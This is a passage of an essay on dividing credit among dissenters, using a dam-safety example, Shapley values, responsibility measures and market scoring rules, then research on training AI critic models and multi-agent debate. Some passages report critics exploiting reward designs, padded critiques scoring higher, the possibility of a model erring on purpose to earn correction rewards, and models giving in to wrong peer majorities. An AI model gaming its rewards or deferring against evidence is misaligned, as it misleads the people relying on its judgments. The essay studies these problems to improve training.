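The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. If the participants joined one at a time, each could be credited with whatever they added on arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival.

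| Order of joining | Whose arrival finds the seam |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Chloe |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | Chloe |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | Chloe |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | Chloe |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | Ben |

Chloe gets 4/6, or 2/3, and Ana and Ben get 1/6 each. With n participants, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include person i. Here |S| is the number of people in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those people arrive before i. For Ana, the only nonzero term comes from the group containing just Chloe, and its fraction is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

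The main argument for this formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a person who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: dividing two rewards separately and adding up each person's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined reward.

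(Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, folds the null-player condition into efficiency and so lists three.)

The null-player condition seems right for Fay, assuming nobody would ever have drilled on her word. Symmetry is more doubtful. Ana and Ben are interchangeable in this value function, so they must get equal shares, although Ana reported a year earlier. Anyone who thinks priority matters has to reject symmetry or include the reporting year in the value function. Efficiency is necessary for dividing a fixed sum of money, but a published acknowledgment isn't a fixed sum, so thanking Ben more warmly needn't take anything from Ana.

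Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, worked through a market with the same structure. Each trader owns a left or a right glove. A pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the Shapley value gives the left glove's owner 2/3 of the dollar and the other two owners 1/6 each. Under competitive pricing, the right gloves would be worth nothing because there are too many of them, and leave-one-out gives the same answer. The Shapley value gives their owners something for their bargaining power, since they could agree to hold gloves back.

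It is reasonable to reward bargaining power in a market, but the dissenters have little of it, because the company already has both reports and Ana can't threaten to take hers back. A better reason to average over orders is that when Ana wrote her memo, she didn't know whether Ben or Chloe would ever come forward. The average measures how much she could expect to contribute if every order of arrival were equally likely, which is a sensible basis for rewarding her decision to speak.

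### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from what caused an outcome. Their degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person alone. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. Someone who isn't a cause of the outcome gets 0.

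Chloe's campaign was essential, so her responsibility for finding the seam is 1. Ana's memo becomes essential after one change, the removal of Ben's report, so her responsibility is 1/2, and so is Ben's. These numbers add up to 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities, and they aren't shares of anything either. To split a sum of money, the company could scale them down to 1/4 for Ana, 1/4 for Ben and 1/2 for Chloe, but nothing in the theory supports doing this. They are more useful for describing how much each person mattered. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), they roughly match how people assign responsibility.

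The answer depends heavily on how much detail the causal model includes. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophy literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw gives them 1/2 each. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. Suzy then gets 1 if the model allows the possibility that Billy's rock would have missed, and 1/2 if it doesn't.

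Ana and Ben might be in the same position. Chloe campaigned from Ana's memo, and perhaps she would have found Ben's report only if the memo had never existed. A model that includes this detail gives Ben no credit, for the same reason it gives Billy none. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can't reflect this difference, because they depend only on what each group would have achieved, not on how the company actually came to drill.

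Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person could expect to have before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them, nobody knows which, has a live bullet. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and everybody else's is 0, but if each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

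The same calculation works for credit. Suppose Ana had good reason to think that her memo had a 30% chance of leading to the discovery of clay, and that nobody else would find it. Her expected responsibility is 0.3, even if Chloe never appears. Because it doesn't depend on whether anyone listened, it is a good basis for a reward meant to get people to speak up. But the company should use the chance Ana had good reason to believe in, even if her own estimate was different. Otherwise Fay, who may be certain that every objection she makes will save a valley, would earn more than anyone. Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous but should have known.

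### Paying people for moving the probability

A market scoring rule takes a different approach, because it pays for information and uses the order in which people actually spoke. Robin Hanson, the economist who gave contrarians such gloomy advice, describes it in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The company posts a probability that there is clay under the wall, and anyone may change it. Once the drilling settles the question, each person receives the score of their own probability minus the score of the one they replaced. With the logarithmic score, the payment in bits if there is clay is:

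log₂ (new probability / old probability)

If there is no clay, the payment uses the probabilities of no clay in the same way. Suppose Ana's memo raises the probability of clay from 5% to 20%. Ben relied largely on the same old map, so his report raises it only to 25%. Chloe's campaign raises it to 70%, and drilling then shows whether there is clay.

| | Probability of clay | Bits paid if there is clay | Bits paid if there isn't |
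|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% to 20% | 2.00 | −0.25 |
| Ben | 20% to 25% | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Chloe | 25% to 70% | 1.49 | −1.32 |
| Drilling | 70% to 100%, or to 0% | 0.51 | 1.74 |

If there is clay, the payments add up to 4.32 bits, which is log₂ (100% / 5%). As Hanson shows, the total depends only on the first and last probabilities, so the company's bill doesn't grow with the number of people who take part. Ana can't raise her payment by splitting her memo in two. If the first half moved the probability to 10% and the second to 20%, she would get 1 bit for each.

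This rule is the only one of the four that subtracts credit when people are wrong. Suppose each of Fay's 100 objections moved the probability of a fault from 5% to 20%, and only 5 of the objections were right. She would gain 10 bits on those five and lose nearly 24 on the other 95. The other formulas would need a separate check on her record.

The rule also gives Chloe a reason not to exaggerate. If the evidence justified only 25%, she would lose an average of 0.62 bits by moving the probability to 70%. If the evidence justified 70% and the company had not read it properly, she could expect to gain 0.64 bits from the same move. So the rule rewards a campaigner for correcting an organization that underreacts, and on average it penalizes her for raising more alarm than the evidence supports, though she may still get lucky in any single case.

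One problem is that the credit depends heavily on who speaks first. Ana gets about six times as much as Ben. If their reports were interchangeable and Ben had written first, he would have got 2.00 bits and she 0.32. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley would, gives each of them 1.16 bits. The gap comes partly from the shared map. If Ben's evidence had been as strong as Ana's and independent of it, he would have moved the probability from 20% to about 54% and earned 1.44 bits.

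Another problem is that bits don't measure usefulness. If, as before, the company should drill once the probability passes 20%, Ben's report made drilling the right decision, because Ana's memo had only raised the probability to 20%. But Ben earned the fewest bits of the three.

Here are the four rules side by side:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Order it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | each person joins last |
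| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | every order is equally likely |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | none, unless the causal model includes one |
| Market scoring rule, in bits | 2.00 | 0.32 | 1.49 | the order in which people spoke |

With this value function, the first three rules also divide the credit the same way whether or not Ana's and Ben's evidence was independent, because either report alone would have been enough.

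### When several people say the same thing

Now suppose that k people report the seam and any one report would be enough. The seam is found when Chloe arrives, except in the orders where she comes first, and the chance that she comes first among k + 1 people is 1/(k + 1). Her Shapley value is therefore k/(k + 1). The k reporters divide the rest equally, so each gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Reports | Chloe | Each reporter | All reporters together |
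|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 1/72 | 1/9 |

Chloe gets more credit the more warnings the company ignored before she came along. This makes some sense, because there were many warnings and few campaigners. But eight people who independently found the clay would share a ninth of the credit between them, which gives people little incentive to report what they see. The formula treats the extra reports as worthless because the value function assigns them no value, even though a second independent report is very useful while people still doubt the first.

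The table also shows the shares if Ana sends her memo again under a false name. She has then written two of the three reports and gets 2/12, the same 1/6 she had before. Ben's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and Chloe gets the difference. A second false name would reduce Ana's share to 3/20. But with nine honest rivals rather than just Ben, Ana would nearly triple her share by sending nine memos instead of one, from 1/110 to 1/38.

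Copying increases the copier's share more reliably when nobody like Chloe is needed. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of two sellers with identical data, who get 1/2 each. If one of them copies her data once and sells it as a third seller's, she gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. With enough copies she can take almost everything. Ana could do the same to Ben if the company read its mail.

The difference comes from when people arrive in the imaginary orders. A copier gets credit only for what the first of her copies to arrive adds, since the later ones add nothing. The more copies she makes, the earlier the first one tends to arrive. This helps her if early arrivals add the most, as they do when any single report is enough, but not if her first copy arrives before Chloe, because a report adds nothing until somebody is there to campaign for it.

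In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study submodular games, in which a person never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original or another copy. Under these conditions, they prove that copying never lowers a person's total Shapley value and can raise it. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches what that person could have achieved alone.

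A person can gain credit by copying herself under the Shapley value, but not under leave-one-out or the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power. The Banzhaf value is the average of what a person adds to every possible group of the other participants, with each group counting equally. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each size of group. Suppose somebody in a three-person game adds 3 alone, 2 to one other person and 1 to both. Her Shapley value and her Banzhaf value are both 2. If she copies herself once, her total Shapley value rises to 7/3 because the weight shifts towards small groups, where she adds more. Her total Banzhaf value is still 2, and further copies reduce it. Under leave-one-out, a single copy reduces her total to zero, since each version makes the other unnecessary.

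The dam case falls outside this theorem because it isn't submodular. Ana adds nothing on her own and 1 once Chloe is there, so her contribution can grow as others join. Returns aren't purely increasing either, since Ana adds nothing again once both Chloe and Ben are there. Copying can therefore lower a Shapley total here, as Ana's second false name shows. The other conclusions still hold. For any value function, k extra copies multiply a person's total Banzhaf value by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is never above 1.

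Under the Banzhaf value, a dissenter can't gain credit by copying her own work, but she can reduce someone else's. In the dam case, the values are 1/4 for Ana, 1/4 for Ben and 3/4 for Chloe. (They add up to more than 1 because the Banzhaf value isn't efficient.) If Ana copies her memo once, which takes little effort, her total stays at 1/4 but Ben's credit falls to 1/8.

### Why full payment and copying don't mix

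Agarwal and colleagues prove that no formula can both pay out the whole reward and resist copying if the sellers are anonymous. Take the earlier case where any report is enough. If the company must treat identical reports alike and pay out everything, two reports get 1/2 each and three get 1/3 each. The company can't tell whether the third came from a new person or from Ana, so Ana can always raise her share from 1/2 to 2/3 by sending a second copy.

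Their solution is to stop paying out the full reward. They calculate each seller's Shapley value and then reduce it according to how closely the seller's data resembles everyone else's. In one version, each identical rival halves a seller's payment, so Ana and Ben would get 1/4 each instead of 1/2. If Ana copied her memo, her total would fall to 1/6, so she has no reason to do it. But half the reward goes unpaid even when both are honest, and Ben loses money for confirming something important. As with the Banzhaf value, Ana could also hurt Ben by copying her memo, which would reduce his payment to 1/12.

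*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes an entry fee instead. Anyone who contributes data must also submit a prediction task and pay to take part, so each false identity costs money. The paper assumes that each participant's data becomes more useful as others add theirs, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. A fee could work for companies that want better predictions, but charging employees to report a danger would stop many genuine reports along with the copies.

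A better solution is to use dates and pay each person for what they added when they spoke. The first report then gets the full reward and a copy gets nothing, which is how a market scoring rule can both pay out the whole reward and make copying unprofitable. This works only if people recognize the copy. If they took a copy of Ana's memo for an equally strong independent report, it would move the probability from 20% to 54% and earn 1.44 bits. Anyone who noticed the copying could expect to profit by moving the probability back to 20%, which gives people a reason to look for copies. The drawback of using dates is that Ben gets little or nothing whenever his honest report adds little to Ana's.

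### What no formula supplies

All of these calculations began with a value function that somebody had to choose. The Shapley value changes a great deal if the company chooses differently:

| What the company needed | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe and either report | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Chloe and both reports | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Either report, without Chloe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
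| Chloe and either report, but finding the clay through Ben's alone is worth only 60% as much | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The last row rewards priority without giving up symmetry. With only Ben's report, the company would have learned of the clay a year later and poured some of the concrete, so Ana's memo was worth more and her share is three times Ben's. But an engineer has to estimate the 60%, which is what a year's delay would have cost.

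Each row is also a claim about what would have happened if somebody had stayed silent, which nobody observed and which people who want more credit will dispute. If a colleague would have campaigned in Chloe's place, the company would have found the seam without her. She then gets no credit under either leave-one-out or the Shapley value, although she did all the campaigning. She can still get credit under the degree of responsibility, as Suzy does, if the causal model records whose campaign actually led to the drilling.

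The company also has to decide who is on the list. Nobody would have found the clay without the drilling crew. If the crew counts as a fourth participant, as essential as Chloe, then Chloe's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 5/12 and Ana's from 1/6 to 1/12. Adding the manager who approved the drilling would reduce Ana's to 1/20. It seems reasonable to leave out people whom the company already paid for their work and could easily have replaced, but the company must make that judgment about fairness before the calculation starts.

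Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a copy. Han and colleagues show that a copier gains almost nothing by slightly altering copies if the altered copies add almost nothing to one another. This helps only if the value function already gives a reworded memo almost no value beyond the original's. Agarwal and colleagues need a measure of similarity between data sets but leave the choice of measure open. The same difficulty arises with text, including the near-duplicates that AI systems produce.

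The right test for dissenters is whether Ben could have written his report if Ana had never written hers, not how similar the reports are. Their reports might be almost identical because they found the same clay, while a plagiarist could rewrite Ana's memo beyond recognition. If Ben couldn't have written his report without hers, then he and Chloe would have found nothing without Ana, and Ben and Chloe's value as a pair is 0 instead of 1. The Shapley values become 1/2 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 1/2 for Chloe. This distinction hardly matters in a data market, because a copied file is as useful to the buyer as the original.

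The company may not know whether Ben had seen the memo. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that he had, linearity lets it average the two answers, which gives Ana 1/3, Ben 1/12 and Chloe 7/12. The company has to estimate that probability by asking Ben how he found the seam and checking his notes.

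## How are AI critics rewarded now, and what happens to AI dissenters who are right?

To train a critic model on the six objections, the dam company's engineer has to decide how to grade them. Developers who train critics of mathematics, computer code and web pages have tried several grading methods. Some reward a critic for being right, as Ana was, and others for getting someone to fix the work, as Chloe did.

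### How a critic learns from its grades

Developers usually train AI critics with reinforcement learning. A language model produces text word by word, and its internal settings determine how likely each word is. The developer gives the model a piece of work, has it write several critiques, and scores each one with a formula called the reward. The developer then adjusts the settings so that critiques scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest less likely.

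Suppose four critiques of the same work score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Training favours the first two because they score above the average of 0.5. If all four score 1, none is above average, so training changes nothing, even if one critique was far more perceptive.

### Being right or getting the work fixed

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on maths problems. An actor model answers a problem, the critic labels the answer right or wrong and comments on it, and the actor then revises its answer. This stage trains only the critic.

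It seems natural to grade the critic by the revised answer, since the purpose of a critique is to improve the work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for computer code, which runs the revised program to see if it works. Xi and colleagues tried three versions on maths:

- Final answer: 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.
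- Change: the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score.
- Correction bonus: 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

None of them worked well. The first two made the critic too cautious, so the actor kept its correct answers but didn't fix many more of its mistakes. These two differ only by the original answer's score, which the critic can't change, so their similar effects aren't surprising. The third made the critic too aggressive, and the actor abandoned correct answers.

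The third version encourages bad objections because a critic's expected reward can be higher for objecting to an answer that is probably right than for approving it. Suppose the critic assigns an 80% probability to an answer being right. Its expected reward for approving is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the actor always switches answers after an objection, and finds the right one whenever the original was wrong, the critic's expected reward for objecting is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

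Xi and colleagues' solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it gets 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not. In the second, it gets:

Reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict was correct)

A further penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage. On a standard set of maths problems, the larger of the two main models tested got 45.7% right without a critic and 58.4% with this one. The critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, against 71.4% for a critic trained only on the revised answers. Removing both the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage reduced the actor's accuracy slightly, from 48.6% to 47.3% in a smaller model.

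The verdict reward favors Ana, because a critic gets it for being right even if nobody listens. A critic gets the revision reward only if the actor does something useful in response, which favors Chloe. This encourages a healthier sort of persuasion than convincing a judge, since a convincing critique receives no reward if the revised answer is wrong. But the critic's score also depends on how good the actor is, so even a perfectly accurate critique may receive no reward if the actor can't fix the mistake.

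Neither reward depends on the critic's reasons. Dev called the dam unsafe, so his verdict was correct. If the company had responded by resurveying the whole site and found the clay, he would have earned full marks for the revision too.

A more detailed verdict can partly solve this. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads the code of a web page and says which items on a list of requirements the page meets. A browser then tests each requirement. The critic's accuracy score is:

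D = (share of failed requirements it caught) + (share of met requirements it passed) − 1

This score also accounts for people like Fay, who object to everything. In the earlier example of 100 claims, five of them false, Fay objected to all 100, and Ana objected to six and was right about three.

| | Verdicts that were correct | D |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5% | 1.00 + 0.00 − 1 = 0 |
| Someone who never objects | 95% | 0.00 + 1.00 − 1 = 0 |
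| Ana | 95% | 0.60 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.57 |

Unlike a reward for correct verdicts, D can distinguish Ana from somebody who never objects. Meng and colleagues use D alone for the first 15 training steps, then add the average improvement in the page when a model acts on the critique. Their model's score on one test of working websites rose from 23.5% to 38.9%. But they also trained the same model to write and repair pages, so we can't credit the whole gain to the critic.

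### Rewarding the one who is criticized

A critic's work is wasted if the other model never changes its answer, and harmful if that model gives up a right answer whenever anybody complains. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, therefore trained the model that receives the criticism. It answers a science question, gets a comment that is hostile, neutral or supportive but contains no new facts, and answers again. Its reward depends on both answers:

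R = 1.0 × [wrong → right] + 0.6 × [right → right] − 1.0 × [right → wrong] − 0.1 × [wrong → wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if what it describes happened and 0 otherwise. The table compares these weights with the three rewards that Xi and colleagues found inadequate, although those rewards were for the critic.

| First answer → second answer | Final answer | Change | Correction bonus | ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
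| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The ReCrit weights favour keeping the first answer. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right and s the chance that a particular new answer is right. Keeping the first answer earns 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, and switching to the new one earns s − p − 0.1(1 − p − s). Switching earns more only if 1.1s is more than 1.6p, so the new answer has to be more than about 1.45 times as likely to be right as the first. If the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, the new answer would only have to be more likely to be right than the first.

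Before training, the larger of the two models averaged 45.4% on three sets of science questions after criticism. Rewarding only the final answer lowered the average slightly, to 45.0%. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised it to 50.1%, and the full system reached 55.6%.

The full system also abandoned more right answers than the untrained model, which did so on 2.7% of questions. The new rewards reduced this to 1.7%, but a separate module that settles the final answer raised it to 4.6%. Corrections rose much more, from 2.8% of questions to 13.5%, so the trade is worthwhile if both kinds of change matter equally, though it may not be for a user who relies on the model to keep a correct but unpopular answer.

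Oddly, under these weights a model gets a higher reward for answering wrongly and then correcting itself than for being right both times. Xu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by concentrating the training on the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell slightly in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one, so there is no clear sign that either learned to make mistakes on purpose.

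In the dam case, ReCrit would train the company's experts by rewarding them for changing their minds about the dam. It would give them a slightly smaller reward for ignoring Fay when she objects to a sound dam. It would also reward Ana for keeping her view when the experts tell her she is wrong.

### Grading each step in hindsight

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a critic to divide credit. Their model answers a question by searching an encyclopedia several times. Most training methods give every search in a successful attempt the same reward, including useless ones. CriticSearch instead shows a second model the whole attempt and the right answer, and has it mark each search good or bad. This critic gets no training of its own. The credit for a search is then:

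Step credit = (1 if good, 0 if bad) / (number of good steps)

Total credit = 0.25 × step credit + 0.75 × credit for the final answer

If three of four searches were good, each of the three gets a third of the step credit. The critic is also supposed to mark redundant searches as bad, which withholds credit from duplicates.

This rewards being on the right track and involves no persuasion. The critic judges with hindsight, like a historian who already knows that the continents moved, so it may give a bad mark to a sensible search that happened to find nothing. In a check on 20 attempts, the best critic's marks matched those of human markers about 80% of the time. Giving every step the grade of the final answer produced the worst match.

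| Training of the larger model | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.3% |
| Critic that can't see the right answer | 36.6% |
| Critic that can see it | 38.4% |

More than half of the improvement therefore depends on having the answer. The rest suggests that someone who can see how an inquiry unfolded can grade its steps usefully before knowing how it ends, which is encouraging for disputes that take longer to settle.

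### A right minority among AI models

Developers also have groups of models debate. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again, and the majority answer usually becomes the group's answer. This doesn't require training a critic, but it works only if a model with the right answer can keep it when several others give wrong ones.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether models give in to peers who agree on a wrong answer. They asked questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and used only those that the model had just answered correctly and whose underlying facts it knew. Three scripted "peers" then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Depending on the model, it gave in 8% to 90% of the time.

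Ni and Zou also looked for the unspoken premise (here, Spain) by translating a model's internal state into the words the model is closest to producing. For models that had given in, the premise score in the table shows how much more often the original premise appeared among the top 100 words than an unrelated control did. A score of 0 means the premise appeared no more often than the control.

| Model | Gave in | Gave in with its earlier answer hidden | Premise score | Premise score with its earlier answer hidden |
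|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A model can output "Rome" while its internal state still indicates Spain. Artificially strengthening the premise sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but had no effect in the other two. The table also shows that three of the four models were less likely to give in when they could see their earlier responses, which supports keeping written records.

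This doesn't prove that the models privately believed their original answers. Ni and Zou point out that a model may work out the premise from the question without believing anything. They also found that when the models debated freely, counting first-round votes by internal state was no more accurate than counting the stated answers.

### What a group loses when dissent is withheld

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when a small minority that is right can win over a group. Their model has three rates:

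- c is how often a member who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often a member who does so also adopts that answer privately.
- γ is how much more often open disagreement turns wrong views into right ones than the reverse.

In each round, the number of members who are right is multiplied by:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical value:

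c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, then c* is about 0.55. The minority grows by 27% a round at first if members withhold their dissent 30% of the time, but shrinks by 28% a round if they withhold it 80% of the time, even though its members were right and some of them still believe they were.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each model told the group with what it answered when told that nobody would see its answer. In the main task, each model had different clues, and only the combined clues revealed the answer. The further a group was above its critical value, the less it gained from discussion. Models withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

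The researchers also controlled the withholding directly in four models. Forcing a model to withhold every time removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing it never to withhold helped only one of the four, because the other three already said the same thing in public and in private.

The models gained more from discussion with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, because with it on they more readily adopted the majority's answer in private. With reasoning on, they also tended to share only the clues that supported their own view. The pattern held on two other tests but was unclear on a third, where open disagreement did more harm than good.

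### When debate helps, and when the majority is right

Some groups of models do correct themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three models logic puzzles about who is lying. Debate raised the share of puzzles that teams solved completely from 17% to 69% on the easiest puzzles and from 3% to 36% on the hardest. Individual models also improved a great deal, so voting alone doesn't explain the gains. But members of a wrong majority corrected themselves only 3.6% to 34.4% of the time, depending on the model, and these reversals had the strongest association with a correct final result.

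Debate made other teams of models less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten combinations of three older models. Compared with a vote before any discussion, debate lowered accuracy in all ten on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school maths, though many of the differences were small.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 686 debates that ended with two models against one. The lone model was right in 175 of them, about a quarter, so groups should not defer to their dissenters as a rule.

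| Rule for overturning the majority | Right answers rescued | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the minority | 175 | 511 |
| Let another language model judge | 70 | 94 |
| Use a statistical program that looks at how the models argued | 39 | 9 |

The statistical program used factors such as whether the others had endorsed the minority's arguments and whether members of the majority had switched sides without giving a reason. He and his colleagues chose its cut-offs using the same debates they tested it on, so its real advantage is probably smaller than the one they measured. It also identified fewer than a quarter of the minorities that were right.

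Ni and Zou chose questions on which the lone model was right, so giving in was always a mistake. In an ordinary debate, a lone model has no such guarantee of being right, and deferring to other models that agree with each other is often sensible. The better remedy is to keep the models from influencing one another until each has given its answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, training a controller to choose which of the others' answers each model sees. The controller's reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model that was right but lost the vote gets no credit for it.

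### When the answer comes years later

All of these experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows, or programs that a computer can test, so it takes seconds to confirm that a dissenter is right. A developer who wanted to grade John Lykoudis's claim that ulcers are infectious would have had to wait 36 years for the answer.

Using expert opinion as a temporary label would make things worse, because for most of those years it would have taught a critic model that Lykoudis was wrong.

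Developers can avoid some of the waiting by taking a model whose training text ends in a particular year, asking it about disputes that people settled later, and grading its probabilities with the Brier score. This rewards accuracy and ignores persuasion, but the answers must not have leaked into the training text. It also works best for disputes that people settle quickly. A model trained on questions that took a year to resolve may learn little about dissent that experts reject for decades.

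An objection gets a label only if somebody checks it. Ana's memo got one because Chloe persuaded the company to drill. If the engineer trains her critic only on checked objections, she will be training it on the ones somebody found convincing, even if her formula rewards only accuracy. If she counts the unchecked ones as false, she will penalize every dissenter who was right and ignored. The company could reduce this bias by checking a few objections at random, including some that persuaded nobody.

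## How should credit be divided among AI-generated objections?

Suppose the dam company's engineer asks two language models to find faults in the plan before the drilling. Model A makes 40 objections that all look different, but 12 of them paraphrase Ana's point about the clay seam and the other 28 are wrong. Model B makes five objections, of which one is about the seam and the other four are wrong.

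Suppose model A raises 40 objections, of which 12 restate one real fault and 28 are wrong, while model B raises 5, of which 1 identifies the same fault and 4 are wrong. If an engineer gives 1 point for each right objection and subtracts 0.1 for each wrong one, A gets 12 − 2.8 = 9.2 and B gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A critic trained on these scores would learn to write like A, even though A found the same fault as B and the company had to read 35 more objections. If paraphrases of one objection share one point, A gets 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 and B still gets 0.6.

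Some of the reasons for favouring Ana over Ben don't apply to models. Ana reported the seam a year before he did, but developers usually have a model write many critiques in parallel, so the order in which they finish doesn't matter. Ana also took a risk by speaking up alone. A model has no job to lose, so it needs no extra reward for courage, though its developer should still avoid training it to agree with everybody. Labels don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the engineer can withhold part of the reward to discourage copying.

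She still has to decide what counts as one objection, what makes an objection right, and how to handle copies, just as the company did with its six human objectors.

### One critique or several claims

Grading each critique as a whole is simplest, but it rewards padding. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early LLM that critiqued code. Contractors planted bugs in programs and rated critiques on whether they caught the planted bug and whether they missed any serious problem. Long critiques that covered many points tended to get higher ratings on both. *Sphinx* (2026) warns that checklists for code review have the same weakness, because a longer comment is likely to satisfy more items.

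In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded critiques point by point. They trained a judge model that reads two answers to a question, writes a critique comparing them and picks the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for picking correctly. With just two options, it will often do so for bad reasons, and training then reinforces those reasons.

Li and colleagues used critiques by human reviewers to train a second model, which writes a list of one to five key points for each pair of answers. Each point makes one claim that somebody could check. A third model then compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as a match, missing or incorrect. A point that the critique covers only partly counts as missing. The critique's score is:

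q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of matches, u the number of missing points and e the number of incorrect ones. The judge gets 1 + 0.5q if it picked the better answer and 0 if it didn't.

The method worked well even though only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples came with human critiques. The larger of the two judges averaged 70.3% on seven tests, compared with 67.4% for a judge rewarded mainly for its picks and 63.1% before training. When Li and colleagues removed only the reward for key points, the share of correct picks with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

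Here is how the same formula would grade objections to the dam, if the list had three key points:

| | There is a seam of clay | It runs under the wall | Wet clay could let the wall slide | q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | match | match | match | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Someone who names no location | match | missing | match | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Eli | match | incorrect | match | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Dev | missing | missing | missing | 0 | 1.00 |

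Eli gets partial credit only because the engineer split the finding into three points. If the engineer had listed a single point, "a seam of clay under the wall could let it slide", Eli and the person who named no location would both score 0.

Dev gave the wrong reason for a correct verdict but still gets two thirds of Ana's reward, and Fay would get the same. An engineer who cares about reasons should give the key points more weight than Li and colleagues did. The formula also slightly rewards vagueness, because a critic that is sure about the clay does better to leave out the location unless it is more than 40% confident of it.

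A bigger problem is that only the listed points count. A's 28 wrong objections would not lower its score if none of them contradicted a point on the list. In practice, Li and colleagues' critiques were no longer than those from other methods, so the judge doesn't seem to have exploited this. A critic that found a real fault missing from the list would also get no credit for it. That matters a great deal for dissent, because a list based on expert opinion would have left out the clay. The engineer should therefore split the critic's own text into claims and check each one.

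### True but beside the point

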